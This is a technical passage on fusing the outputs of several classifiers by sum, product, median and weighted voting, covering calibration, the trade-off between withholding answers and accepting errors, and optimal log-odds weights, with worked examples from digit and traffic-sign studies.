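Kittler and colleagues worked out how such errors spread. Suppose the classifiers' scores for a class should be P₁ to P_R and are off by e₁ to e_R. If the errors are small compared with the scores, the product for that class is off by a factor of about

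1 + e₁/P₁ + … + e_R/P_R,

while the sum is off by a factor of

1 + (e₁ + … + e_R) / (P₁ + … + P_R).

In the product, each error is divided by its own score, which is less than 1, so the error grows, especially when the score is close to zero. In the sum, the errors are divided by the total of all the scores, which is usually more than 1 for the most likely class, so they shrink. If the third classifier's score for A should have been 0.007 instead of 0.001, the error reduces A's product to a seventh of its proper value but reduces A's sum by only 0.3 percent.

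They tested the rules on two tasks. In one, four types of classifier read 2,213 handwritten digits from envelopes. In the other, a system checked people's identity from a frontal picture of the face, a profile and a voice recording. The identity results are *equal error rates*, measured at the threshold where the system rejects genuine users as often as it accepts impostors.

| Rule | Digits read correctly | Identity check, equal error rate |
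|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 94.77% | 1.4% |
| Median | 98.19% | 1.2% |
| Sum | 98.05% | 0.7% |
| Majority | 97.96% | not tested |
| Maximum | 93.93% | 12.2% |
| Minimum | 86.00% | 4.5% |
| Product | 84.69% | 1.4% |

On the digits, scores of zero made the product rule less accurate than the worst of the four classifiers, which read 90.85 percent correctly. One classifier broke each digit into lines, curves and loops and compared the result with stored prototypes. When no prototype matched, it gave all ten digits a score of zero, so all ten products were zero too. Another, a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of sequences, here the rows and columns of the image), often gave a wrong answer with complete confidence. Kittler and colleagues list 20 digits that this model misread and the sum rule corrected. In 15 of them, the model had given the true digit a score of 0.00.

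The digit results don't really support a ranking of the top three rules, although the paper became known for finding that the sum rule beats the others. The sum rule made 43 errors, the median about 40 and the majority vote about 45. The sum rule's lead is clearer in the identity check, but that test had only 37 genuine users. The digits provide much stronger evidence against the product and minimum rules, which each made more than 300 errors. The product rule did better in the identity check, where the face and voice measurements were only weakly correlated, as the derivation requires. The experimenters could not check the correlation for the digits.

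Other experiments gave similar results, but the best rule was not always the same. Masakuna, Utete and Kroon (2020), in *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs*, combined five classifiers on seven data sets and found that the sum rule generally did better than the majority vote and the product rule. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, found that the product rule was best for linear classifiers and the median for nearest-neighbour classifiers. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the training examples most similar to the new one and can score each class by its share of those examples. A class with no examples among the neighbours then gets a score of zero, which may be why the product rule did less well with these classifiers.

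### When a vote beats a sum

Whether to add scores or count labels depends on how the errors in the scores are distributed. Kittler and Alkoot (2003), in *Sum versus vote fusion in multiple classifier systems*, compared the two methods for two classes and equally good classifiers with independent score errors. If the errors are Gaussian, the sum always does better than the vote. Simulations showed that the vote can do better if the error distribution has heavy tails, so that very large errors are less rare.

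This is the same trade-off as between the mean and the median of thermometer readings, because voting gives each classifier only one vote, however extreme its score. With two classes and an odd number of classifiers, the median rule on scores gives the same result as a majority vote, because the median score is above one half exactly when most of the scores are.

A vote has a different weakness when the classifiers are not equally good. Alkoot and Kittler, in *Investigating The Fusion of Classifiers Designed Under Different Bayes Errors*, found that adding a weaker classifier made the vote worse but did not affect the sum. A plausible explanation is that a weak classifier is often uncertain, and its uncertain scores contribute little to a sum, while its label counts as much as any other in a vote. This explanation holds only if the weak classifier's scores reflect its uncertainty.

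### Three networks reading German traffic signs

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* compares most of these rules on a task that clearly affects safety. The researchers trained three neural networks of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) on the same pictures to recognise 43 types of sign. They used half of the 12,630 test pictures to set the weights and the other half to compare the voters.

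They also graded every possible confusion between two signs as severe, minor or harmless. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 is severe because the car could speed up and cause an accident, while reading "pedestrian crossing" as "school crossing" is harmless. Each network's risk score is its average penalty per picture, with 10 points for a severe error, 1 for a minor one and 0 for a harmless one. The weights are inversely proportional to the risk scores, which gave AlexNet 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. For comparison, the experimenters prompted GPT-4o, a large language model, for weights based on the same data and got 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419.

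The table shows the results on normal pictures, first for the original division and then for a second random division of the same test set.

| System | Accuracy | Severe errors | Accuracy, second division | Severe errors, second division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet alone | 94.17% | 45 | 94.28% | 33 |
| VGG16 alone | 97.37% | 20 | 97.34% | 20 |
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 98.16% | 16 |
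| Majority | 97.88% | 17 | 97.89% | 16 |
| Label vote, risk weights | 97.13% | 16 | 98.16% | 16 |
| Label vote, GPT-4o weights | 98.24% | 15 | 98.29% | 14 |
| Score sum, no weights | 98.32% | 14 | 98.34% | 15 |
| Score sum, risk weights | 98.40% | 11 | 98.35% | 14 |
| Score sum, GPT-4o weights | 98.50% | 13 | 98.61% | 14 |

All three score sums beat the best single network, but not by much. On the 6,315 pictures of the first comparison, EfficientNetB0 made about 118 errors, the plain sum 106 and the risk-weighted sum 101. The most striking result is the drop from 17 to 11 in severe errors, which the weights were designed to reduce. In the second division, the same method only reduced them from 16 to 14. These counts are so small that the ranking depends on a few pictures. GPT-4o's weights gave the highest accuracy in both divisions, so the main evidence for the risk-based weights is the drop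 in severe errors in the first one.

The majority vote did worse than EfficientNetB0 alone, which seems to confirm the paper's criticism of majority voting. But the result depends heavily on how the vote was decided when all three networks disagreed. In those cases the experimenters used the label from AlexNet, the least accurate of the three. The row for the label vote with GPT-4o's weights shows how much this choice matters.

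### What weights can do in a vote among three

When three channels vote with labels, weights have surprisingly little effect. There are only two possibilities, leaving aside exact ties:

- One channel has more than half of the total weight. The other two together can never outweigh it, so the output is always that channel's label, and the other channels might as well be switched off.
- No channel has more than half. Any two channels then outweigh the third, so whenever two agree, their label wins. The weights matter only if all three disagree, and in that case the heaviest channel decides.

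A weighted label vote among three channels is therefore either a copy of one channel's output or a majority vote with a tie-break. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the same outputs as weights of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03.

GPT-4o's weights are all below one half, so they produce a majority vote in which EfficientNetB0 breaks ties. The experiment's plain majority vote used the same rule but with AlexNet breaking ties. The two votes can differ only on pictures to which the three networks gave three different labels, yet accuracy is 98.24 percent with EfficientNetB0 as the tie-breaker and 97.88 percent with AlexNet, a difference of about 23 pictures. With EfficientNetB0 breaking ties, the majority vote beats the best single network in both divisions. The plain vote's result therefore reflects the choice of AlexNet as tie-breaker more than any weakness of majority voting.

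The risk-based weights give EfficientNetB0 0.573, more than half the total. The weighted label vote should therefore match EfficientNetB0 on every picture, with 98.13 percent accuracy and 17 severe errors. But the paper reports 97.13 percent and 16, as does the 2024 workshop version by Gao and colleagues. These figures can't be right if the voter worked as described. In the second division, the vote matches EfficientNetB0 exactly, as it does on ArTS, another set of traffic signs, so 97.13 is probably a misprint for 98.13.

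The reported numbers of severe errors seem to contain a separate mistake. The paper also gives each system a safety score, 1/(1 + risk), which can be recalculated from the error counts. For the weighted vote, the reported 16 severe and 27 minor errors would give 97.12 percent, but the printed score is 96.96, close to the 96.97 that 17 severe errors would give. For the majority vote, the reported 17 severe and 56 minor errors would give 96.54 percent, but the printed score is 96.69, exactly what 16 severe errors would give. Someone may have swapped the two severe error counts, in which case the majority vote made 16 severe errors in the first division, one fewer than the best network.

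Weights have a more gradual effect on a sum of scores. Suppose EfficientNetB0 gives one sign 0.55 and another 0.45, and both of the other networks give the first sign 0.01 and the second 0.99. With the risk-based weights, the totals are 0.32 for the first sign and 0.68 for the second, so the second sign wins. If EfficientNetB0 had given the first sign 0.95, that sign would have won with a total of 0.55. The other two networks can therefore overrule EfficientNetB0, which has the largest weight, only when it is not confident. Finding the best weights, or training a combiner to learn them, requires data on how each classifier errs, and a voter that uses such data is doing sensor fusion.

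### Calibration

Adding or multiplying scores only makes sense if a score of 0.9 means the same thing for every classifier. A classifier's scores are *calibrated* if they match how often its answers are right, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Many classifiers' scores are not calibrated. Gao and colleagues warn that wrong answers can have high scores and right answers can have low ones.

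Different classifiers often produce different kinds of scores. In the digit experiment of Kittler and colleagues, the neural network's scores were its ten outputs divided by their total. The prototype classifier derived its scores from a measure of distance, and the hidden Markov model used a procedure for scoring sequences. All the scores lay between 0 and 1, so they could be added, but a 0.8 from one classifier was not necessarily as reliable as a 0.8 from another.

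An example with two classes shows what can go wrong. Two calibrated classifiers give A scores of 0.30 and 0.25, so both prefer B. A third gives A 0.99, but its answers with that score are right only 80 percent of the time. The effect depends on the rule:

- **Sum.** The totals are 1.54 for A and 1.46 for B, so A wins. With a calibrated score of 0.80 from the third classifier, they would be 1.35 and 1.65, and B would win. Overconfidence works like extra weight that nobody decided to give.
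- **Product.** A wins by 0.074 to 0.005, but with the calibrated score B would win by 0.105 to 0.060. The product is even more sensitive than the sum near zero. If the third classifier gave B 0.001 instead of 0.01, B's product would fall tenfold while its sum would hardly change.
- **Maximum and minimum.** Both pick A, because the third classifier has the most extreme scores. If one classifier is always more extreme than the others, it wins every disagreement, whether or not it deserves to. In this example, calibrating the third classifier would not change the result, since 0.80 is still the highest score.
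- **Median.** It picks B in either case, since with two classes it matches the majority vote. With more classes it is less safe. In the first example of this section, A's median was 0.50 and B's was 0.45, and a small correction to the scores of the first two classifiers would have reversed the order.

Majority, plurality and Borda votes ignore the size of the scores, so they avoid this problem as long as each classifier ranks the classes in the right order. This is an advantage of label voting when nobody has checked the calibration.

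If all the classifiers are overconfident, the sum rule loses most of its advantage over a vote. Scores of 0.999 and 0.001 are almost 1 and 0, so adding them is almost the same as counting votes. The sum then matters only when the votes are tied, and it breaks the tie by differences in the third decimal place.

Fixed weights don't solve the problem either. The risk-based weights for the traffic signs reflect how often and how badly each network errs, but not whether its scores are higher on the pictures it gets right. A weight also reduces all of a network's scores by the same factor, so it can't correct a network that is reliable on clear pictures but overconfident on blurred ones. A designer can instead compare each network's scores with its results on pictures it wasn't trained on, and adjust the scores before combining them. That adjustment holds only for pictures similar to those used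 in the comparison.

The combined score may be miscalibrated even when every classifier is calibrated. If two classifiers both give class A a score of 0.9, the average is 0.9, while the product rule gives 0.988 after rescaling. The product is right if the classifiers use independent evidence, and the average is right if they use the same evidence. Two networks classifying the same image usually use partly overlapping evidence, so neither figure is reliable.

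Masakuna and colleagues developed a rule that repeatedly adjusts the classifiers' scores towards each other until they agree. It was more accurate than the sum, product, majority and Borda rules on six of their seven data sets, but its scores can be extreme. In their worked example, one classifier gives two classes 0.3 and 0.7 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.55 to 0.45, but after seven rounds their rule gives the first class a score above 0.9999. They state that the rule's outputs are not calibrated and that it doesn't suit systems that need probabilities for further processing. One such system is a voter that abstains when the combined score is too low, which would almost never abstain with this rule.

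## Withholding an answer when classifiers disagree

When two classifiers disagree, a voter can leave the case undecided instead of naming a class. The rest of the system can then react to the missing answer, whereas it can't detect a wrong answer that the voter has accepted.

Voters also withhold some answers that would have been right. Reducing accepted errors therefore usually leaves more cases undecided, as it did in the 1997 tests of voters for numbers. An error rate means little without the share of cases left undecided, because a voter that never answers makes no errors.

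### Agreement and margin

A designer can allow undecided results by requiring either *agreement* between labels, as the agreement-based voters do for numbers, or a *margin*, a minimum gap between the best and second-best scores. Suppose a digit reader gives 4 a score of 0.48 and 9 a score of 0.46. Its label is 4, but the gap is only 0.02, so the result is undecided if the required margin is 0.2.

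Requiring agreement and requiring a large margin catch different errors. If one network reads a 4 as a 9 with a score of 0.99 and a second network reads it correctly, the first network's margin is large, but the labels differ, so the agreement rule withholds the answer. If both networks narrowly prefer 9, their labels match, but the margin rule withholds the answer because both margins are small. Checking agreement takes at least two classifiers but uses only their labels. A margin can be computed from one classifier, but it is useful only if the size of the scores is meaningful, which brings back the problem of calibration. A voter can also require both.

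### Two networks reading the same digits

Doran and Reif tested both methods on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used five *binary neural networks*, which store each number in one or two bits so that they run fast on small hardware. Two were fully connected (LFC) and three were convolutional (CNV), a type designed for images. In the network names, W1A2 means one bit for each weight and two for each activation (a neuron's output). Individually, the LFC networks classified 98.40 and 98.49 percent of the test digits correctly. The CNV networks classified 99.58 (W1A1), 99.51 (W1A2) and 99.61 percent (W2A2) correctly, but took at least 40 times as long per image as the LFC networks.

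*Logical voting* gave a digit only if two networks chose the same one. Otherwise, the result was undecided. *Arithmetic voting* applied the sum rule to the two networks' scores, so it always produced an answer. Only the CNV networks produced scores that could be added.

| CNV pair | Agreement: right | Accepted errors | Undecided | Addition: right | Accepted errors | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
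| W1A1 and W1A2 | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 99.63% | 0.37% | 2.9 |
| W1A1 and W2A2 | 99.46% | 0.24% | 0.30% | 99.63% | 0.37% | 2.3 |
| W1A2 and W2A2 | 99.38% | 0.25% | 0.37% | 99.66% | 0.34% | 4.1 |

Addition definitely improves the share of correctly read digits, as Doran and Reif say, but it also accepts more wrong answers. It can't change the result on an image where the two networks agree, because a digit that has the highest score in both also has the highest total. Addition therefore differs from withholding an answer only on the disputed images. The first pair of networks disagreed on 46 images, and addition got 30 right and 16 wrong, which raised accepted errors from 21 to 37.

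Doran and Reif call a false identification a dangerous failure, and by that standard addition is the more dangerous of the two voters. They treat addition's higher accuracy as a secondary result because they felt they didn't yet understand how the logical vote behaved.

What puzzled them was the share of correct answers. They had expected the better network to read every digit that the weaker one could read, so that the pair would agree correctly on 99.51 percent of the images, the weaker network's own score. The actual figure was 99.33 percent. The published percentages are enough to work out what happened on the 46 disputed images:

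- On 25 of them, only W1A1 was right.
- On 18, only W1A2 was right.
- On the remaining 3, both were wrong but chose different digits.

The vote depends on this overlap, which Doran and Reif thought was a bad sign for safety. W1A1 alone made 42 errors. The vote caught 21 of them, including 18 on images that the weaker network classified correctly. If the weaker network had been right only where the better one was, it could have exposed an error only by making a different error on the same image.

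Pairing two types of network gave fewer accepted errors but left many more images undecided. LFC W1A2 and CNV W1A1 agreed on a wrong digit in 17 images, compared with 21 for the first CNV pair, and left 152 undecided, compared with 46. CNV W1A1 alone had classified 127 of those 152 correctly.

The accepted errors are also far more common than they would be if the networks failed independently. W1A1 is wrong on 0.42 percent of images and W1A2 on 0.49 percent, so independent networks would both be wrong on about 0.002 percent, or one image in 50,000, including cases where they choose different wrong digits. The measured rate of accepted errors is 0.21 percent, about a hundred times higher, because some images cause errors in both networks.

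### How much worse is a wrong answer than no answer?

The choice between the two voters depends on how much worse an accepted error is than an undecided case. Let r be the penalty for an accepted error, 1 the penalty for an undecided case, and 0 the penalty for a right answer. For the first pair, the total penalty over the 10,000 images is 21r + 46 with agreement and 37r with addition. Agreement has the lower total penalty if 16r is more than 46, so r must be above about 2.9.

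If a wrong answer is twice as bad as no answer, the total penalty is 88 for agreement and 74 for addition. If it is ten times as bad, the penalties are 256 and 370. The break-even figure is the number of disputed images divided by the number of them that addition got wrong. For the other two pairs, it is 2.3 and 4.1. These figures are rough. The 4.1 is based on nine errors, and three more would have reduced it to 3.1. The three pairs also share networks and test images, so they aren't independent measurements.

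There is also an upper limit on r. The first pair agreed on 9,954 images and was wrong on 21 of them, so if an accepted error is more than 474 times as bad as an undecided case, never answering is better than answering on agreement. A system with such a high r needs better classifiers or a stricter voter.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single score. If a classifier's top class has a calibrated score of p, answering has an expected loss of (1 − p)r and withholding has a loss of 1, so the voter should withhold when p is below 1 − 1/r. With r = 10 the threshold is 0.90, and with r = 100 it is 0.99. With r = 2.9 it is about 0.65, which is the share of the 46 disputed images that addition got right. *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution* (2026) credits Chow with working out the optimal trade between errors and rejections. It also gives the example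 of Geifman and El-Yaniv, who reached an error rate of 2 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by answering on only 60 percent of the images. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was anywhere in the classifier's top five.

This also shows that the comparison between agreement and addition was somewhat uneven, since only one of the voters could withhold an answer. A fairer test would let the voter that adds scores withhold an answer too, whenever the margin between the two highest totals was too small. If the margin were set so that this voter also left 46 images undecided, the number of errors among the remaining images would show which method picks out the doubtful images better. Doran and Reif didn't report such a test.

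### Thresholds, split training sets and rotated digits

In tests on single networks, raising the required margin between the scores of the top two digits slightly reduced accepted errors and left more cases undecided. The threshold needed for a given level of errors differed for each CNV network, so a designer has to set it separately for each one. Exact ties, where the margin is zero, occurred only in poorly trained networks. When trained on 1,000 images instead of 60,000, the three CNV networks each had between three and eight ties on the test set.

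Doran and Reif also created diversity through the training data. They split the 60,000 images into two halves, trained one copy of the same network on each half, and added the copies' scores. For W1A1, the two copies read 99.42 and 99.56 percent of the digits correctly, and their sum 99.57 percent. The results for the other two designs were similar. Doran and Reif consider this approach promising because it works with unmodified networks. But in all three designs, one network trained on all the images did slightly better than the pair (99.58 percent for W1A1) with half the computation. The split would be worthwhile if the two copies disagreed on the images they misread, but the paper gives combined results only for the summed scores, so we can't tell whether they did.

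In the last experiment, Doran and Reif took 11 images of the digit 8 that CNV W1A1 had misclassified and rotated each through a full circle in one-degree steps. The network classified every image correctly at some angles. At about 340 degrees, a tilt of 20 degrees from upright, it classified 10 of the 11 correctly. But digits it had already classified correctly usually kept their label when rotated by up to 10 degrees.

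This suggests that a voter could run one network on several rotated copies of an image and withhold the answer if the labels differ. But the experimenters knew that the 11 images were eights, whereas a working system has no correct label to compare the outputs with. Its designers would also need to know how often a tilt of 20 degrees changes a correct label. Some rotations are plainly unsuitable, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

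*Meet MASKS* (Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar, 2020) combines altered inputs with several classifiers. Each classifier labels the original image and several slightly changed versions, producing a set of possible classes. The voter answers only if exactly one class appears in every classifier's set. For example, if one classifier's set contains 3 and 8 and another's contains 8 and 0, the voter answers 8, even though neither classifier was consistent by itself. On three image collections, including MNIST, the method's error rate was about a tenth of the individual classifiers'. The method can still fail if the only class common to all the sets is wrong.

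Doran and Reif's figures come from a single easy data set and from pairs of classifiers. MNIST digits are clean, centred and always one of ten classes, so the tests include no inputs such as a letter B or a half-hidden road sign. With two channels, the voter accepts a label only when both agree. A third channel would let it accept a label that any two share, so it would label some of the disputed images, correctly or incorrectly.

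### Classifiers that reject their own doubtful answers

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2024), Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues apply the same idea to a wider range of tasks. They propose surrounding a classifier with components that try to detect its wrong answers and withhold them, even if this lowers accuracy. They measure the share of the classifier's errors that the system withholds and the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

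Doran and Reif's first pair fits this scheme if W1A1 is the main classifier and W1A2 the check. The check withholds 46 answers, of which 21, or 46 percent, were wrong. Those 21 are half of W1A1's 42 errors. Dividing 1 by the 46 percent gives a break-even ratio of 2.2, so withholding is better than always answering with W1A1 if a wrong answer is more than 2.2 times as bad as a withheld one. The earlier figure of 2.9 was higher because it compared withholding with addition, which gets more of the disputed images right than W1A1 alone. The next table applies the same calculation to three of Zoppi and colleagues' results.

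| Classifier and check | Errors before | Errors after | Withheld | Withheld answers that were wrong | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, W1A1 checked by W1A2 | 0.42% | 0.21% | 0.46% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Network attacks, random forest, input and score checks | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Network attacks, logistic regression, score of at least 0.8 | 24.47% | 1.70% | 62.12% | 37% | 2.7 |
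| Air and oil leaks, XGBoost, input check | 12.57% | 0.13% | 12.5% | 99% | 1.01 |

A wrong answer need only be about three times as bad as a missing one for withholding to be worthwhile. But some systems may not be able to work with a quarter or more of their answers missing. Zoppi and colleagues say the random forest may lose too much by withholding, since 59 percent of the answers it withheld would have been right.

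The third row shows the danger of using the same score threshold for every classifier. A threshold of 0.8 made logistic regression withhold 62 percent of its answers on this task. In the follow-up study, *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025), the same threshold withheld none of a decision tree's answers, because the tree gave every answer a score of 1.

The result in the last row is close to ideal, but it probably overstates how well the method would work in service. The experimenters left some faults out of the training data to simulate unfamiliar inputs, and a second classifier had to recognise those inputs as unfamiliar. Such a checker normally learns from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data, but nobody has examples of every unfamiliar input before the system is in service.

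The follow-up study compared more designs, including a vote in which at least k of n classifiers had to agree and each could withhold its own answer. This vote accepted the fewest wrong answers of all the designs, on both tabular data and images. The result supports using agreement beyond handwritten digits, although the vote also rejected many correct answers.

The vote did less well at recognising unfamiliar images. Khokhar and colleagues altered photographs, for example by adding noise, shifting colours or rotating them 90 degrees, and counted how many each design rejected. The vote rejected 25 percent of the altered food photographs and 37 percent of the altered flower photographs, while a design that inspected the input rejected 86 and 83 percent. Some of the altered images were probably still easy to classify, so not every answer was an error. But classifiers can agree on an image that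 none of them has learned to handle, and a voter that checks only for agreement will then output their answer.

A monitor can also treat disagreement as one warning sign among several. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents SPROUT, a program that calculates up to nine kinds of measure for each answer. Some are based on the scores or on how unusual the input is, and others on whether additional classifiers choose the same class as the main one. A random forest that has learned from earlier errors then decides whether to reject the answer. In tests on 35 data sets, SPROUT rejected a significant share of the errors, and in some cases all of them.

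One of its formulas for disagreement seems to be wrong as printed. The measure is positive if a checking classifier agrees with the main one and negative if it disagrees, and a value of 1 is supposed to mean high confidence that the answer is correct. But the measure's size is the entropy of the checker's scores, which is largest when the checker is most uncertain. A value of 1 would therefore mean that the checker agreed but had no real preference. The random forest can probably compensate for this, since it learns what each value means, but a designer who used the measure with a fixed threshold would get the opposite of the intended result.

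### When the system can't stop

Zoppi and Khokhar (2025), in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that engineers should design and evaluate a classifier together with the system that must handle its missing answers. According to Khokhar and colleagues, railway systems already treat a component as broken if it sends nothing for several cycles, and then go to a safe state. Aircraft, however, have to keep working without the answer.

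Cars are somewhere in between, because they can brake, but braking hard on a busy road is dangerous too. Suppose a car classifies ten images a second and brakes hard whenever the result is undecided. At the digit readers' undecided rate of 0.46 percent, it would brake hard about every 22 seconds. At their accepted error rate of 0.21 percent, it would also accept a wrong answer about every 48 seconds. A voter for single images is therefore rarely enough to control such a system directly.

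The simplest response is to wait for the next image. A car approaching a road sign sees it many times, and Khokhar and colleagues consider an occasional rejection acceptable if the car recognises the sign early enough to react. Waiting works for a passing reflection, but a sign covered in snow may produce an undecided result in every image. Each successive undecided result also does more harm than the last, so the fixed cost of 1 in the calculation above is a simplification. Holding the last valid answer while waiting is also risky, as the A330's 1.2-second hold showed.

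The system can also consult another source, such as a map with satellite positioning, or ask the driver to take over. A map is a useful check because it fails for different reasons than a camera, but it won't show a temporary speed limit. A driver needs time to understand the situation, so a handover is of little use when a pedestrian is two seconds ahead.

Sometimes the car can act safely without knowing which of the disputed labels is right. If one network reads a speed limit as 50 and another reads 80, the car can keep to 50. If one reads "stop" and the other "give way", it can stop. The designer has to decide in advance which of two labels is more cautious, much as the traffic-sign researchers graded confusions by severity. But the cautious label isn't always safe, since a car that slows to 30 on a motorway because of one misread sign may be hit from behind.

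The system can also pass the case to another classifier. In a *recovery block*, an older technique from software engineering, a second program runs only if the system rejects the first one's result, then a third, and so on. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with classifiers that rarely err but often withhold an answer, and ending with ones that seldom withhold. They tested this with and without a final classifier that almost always answers. On images, the version with that final classifier left few cases undecided but made many errors, much like an ordinary classifier with no checks.

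## When voting becomes sensor fusion

A designer who knows that one channel is better than the others can give it more weight, but the system then depends on that channel remaining better. Doran and Reif separate voting from sensor fusion, but other engineers separate them differently or not at all. Parhami calls any module that combines inputs a "fuser", even if it only takes a majority. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* notes that researchers have classified voters far less thoroughly than the redundancy schemes around them.

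### Three questions about a combining rule

Three questions help to place a rule between voting and fusion:

1. Do all the channels have to report the same quantity?
2. Does the rule need a model of how each channel errs?
3. Can the rule return an answer that no channel gave?

The answers are yes, no and no for a majority vote on labels, and no, yes and yes for the car that locates a cyclist with a camera and a radar. Most other rules are somewhere in between.

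| Rule | Same quantity? | Model of errors? | New answer possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of labels | yes | no | no |
| Median of three readings | yes | no | no |
| Majority within a tolerance | yes | one tolerance for all channels | yes, between agreeing readings |
| Mean | yes | no | yes |
| Sum of scores | yes | no, but scores must be comparable | yes |
| Weighted label vote | yes | one number per channel | no |
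| Camera and radar fusion | no | yes | yes |

Elmenreich and Peti (2001), in *Achieving Dependability in Time-Triggered Networks by Sensor Fusion*, say that the inputs to fusion, unlike those to a vote, don't have to be replicas of each other or even close in value. The distinction is not always clear, because a designer can often convert one quantity into another first. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gives the example of a pressure gauge that serves as a thermometer, because the gas law links pressure to temperature. A voter can then compare its readings with those of real thermometers, although a gas leak would look like a change in temperature.

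Whether a rule can return an answer that none of its inputs gave matters more for labels than for numbers. A value between two temperature readings is still a valid temperature, but the sum rule can pick a class that no classifier ranked first.

The need for an error model is probably the most important of the three for safety, because a fault changes how a channel errs. A median has no error model that a fault could invalidate, while a weighted vote has a very small one. Elmenreich and Peti's network shows how easily weighted voting becomes fusion. When it has to select one value instead of averaging, it adds up the confidence of all the sensors that report the same value. In their example, two sensors report 15 with confidences of 8 and 6, and a third reports 14 with a confidence of 13, so the network selects 15.

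### The best weights for yes-or-no votes

For yes-or-no answers, probability theory gives the best weights. Chair and Varshney (1986) derived them in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* for sensors that each decide whether a target is present. The economists Nitzan and Paroush had found the same rule for groups of experts in 1982, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013). *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks* credits Chow with a proof for pattern recognisers, an older name for classifiers.

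Suppose that channel i is right with probability pᵢ, that the channels err independently, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone votes. The derivation has three steps:

1. If the truth is "yes", the probability of the votes that came in is a product with a factor pᵢ for every "yes" vote and 1 − pᵢ for every "no" vote. If the truth is "no", the two factors change places.
2. Divide the first product by the second. Each "yes" vote contributes pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) and each "no" vote contributes the inverse. The result is the odds that "yes" is right.
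3. Take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. Each "yes" vote adds the weight wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) and each "no" vote subtracts it. The voter answers "yes" if the total is positive.

This rule always picks the more probable answer, so no other rule that uses only the votes can be right more often. If all the channels are equally accurate and better than chance, their weights are equal and the rule is a majority vote. A channel that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight because the opposite of its answer is usually right.

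If the two answers are not equally likely before the vote, the voter adds ln(P(yes)/P(no)) to the total. This term can outweigh a unanimous vote, so the rule can return an answer that no channel gave. For example, three "yes" votes from channels with an accuracy of 0.6 multiply the odds of "yes" by 1.5³, or about 3.4. If "yes" is true in only one case in a hundred, "no" is still far more likely after those votes.

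In Chair and Varshney's version, a sensor can also miss targets and raise false alarms at different rates. A "yes" vote adds ln(P_D/P_F), where P_D is the probability of detecting a target that is present and P_F is the probability of a false alarm. A "no" vote adds ln((1 − P_D)/(1 − P_F)), which is normally negative. The threshold depends on how common targets are and how serious each kind of error is.

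Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, note that when sensors and their decision rules are identical, the optimal fusion rule reduces to k-out-of-n. The two-out-of-three voter is therefore also an optimal fusion rule under the right assumptions. They also report that identical sensors sometimes perform best with different decision rules, a form of deliberate diversity, although using the same rule for all of them often reduces performance little or not at all.

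Take three channels with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first channel outweighs the other two together and the voter simply copies it. The system is right with probability 0.90. An unweighted majority is right in three situations:

- All three channels are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The strong channel and exactly one weak channel are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.432.
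- Only the two weak channels are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036.

The total is 0.792, so the majority vote is less accurate than the strong channel alone. Under log-odds weights, one of three channels should decide alone when its odds of being right are greater than the product of the other two channels' odds. Here the strong channel's odds are 9, and the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the other two channels each have an accuracy of 0.6, a channel should decide alone when it is right more than about 69 percent of the time.

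With only two channels, the optimal rule always follows the better one. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives a success rate of p₁ for this rule when the accuracies are p₁ > p₂ > 0.5. A second channel that gives only a yes-or-no label therefore doesn't make a forced answer more accurate. It helps by exposing disagreement, so that the voter can withhold the answer.

If one channel has an accuracy of 0.9 and four others have 0.7, the weights are 2.20 for the strong channel and 0.85 for each of the others, so the strong channel is outvoted only if all four others vote against it. The weighted vote is right with probability 0.917, compared with 0.9 for the strong channel alone and 0.890 for a plain majority.

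### When the weights no longer fit

Now suppose the strong channel fails without anyone noticing and is then right only one time in ten. The voter keeps using the old weight.

| Channels | Rule | Strong channel at 0.9 | Strong channel at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Log-odds weights | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | Majority | 0.792 | 0.408 |
| 0.9 and four at 0.7 | Log-odds weights | 0.917 | 0.315 |
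| 0.9 and four at 0.7 | Majority | 0.890 | 0.678 |

If the strong channel is in its failed state for a fraction f of the time, the average accuracy with three channels is 0.900 − 0.800f for the weighted rule and 0.792 − 0.384f for the majority. The weighted rule therefore has the better average unless f exceeds about 0.26, and a channel that failed that often would be very poor. With five channels, the weights improve the average by less, and this threshold falls to about 0.07.

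But an average is not always the right measure. A plant with a dangerous failure mode may need a voter that still works reasonably well during the failure, and the majority is clearly better for that. An accuracy of 0.1 is also extreme, like that of a sensor with its output inverted. If the strong channel's accuracy falls only to chance, 0.5, the three-channel weighted rule achieves 0.50 and the majority 0.60, and the break-even share rises to about 52 percent.

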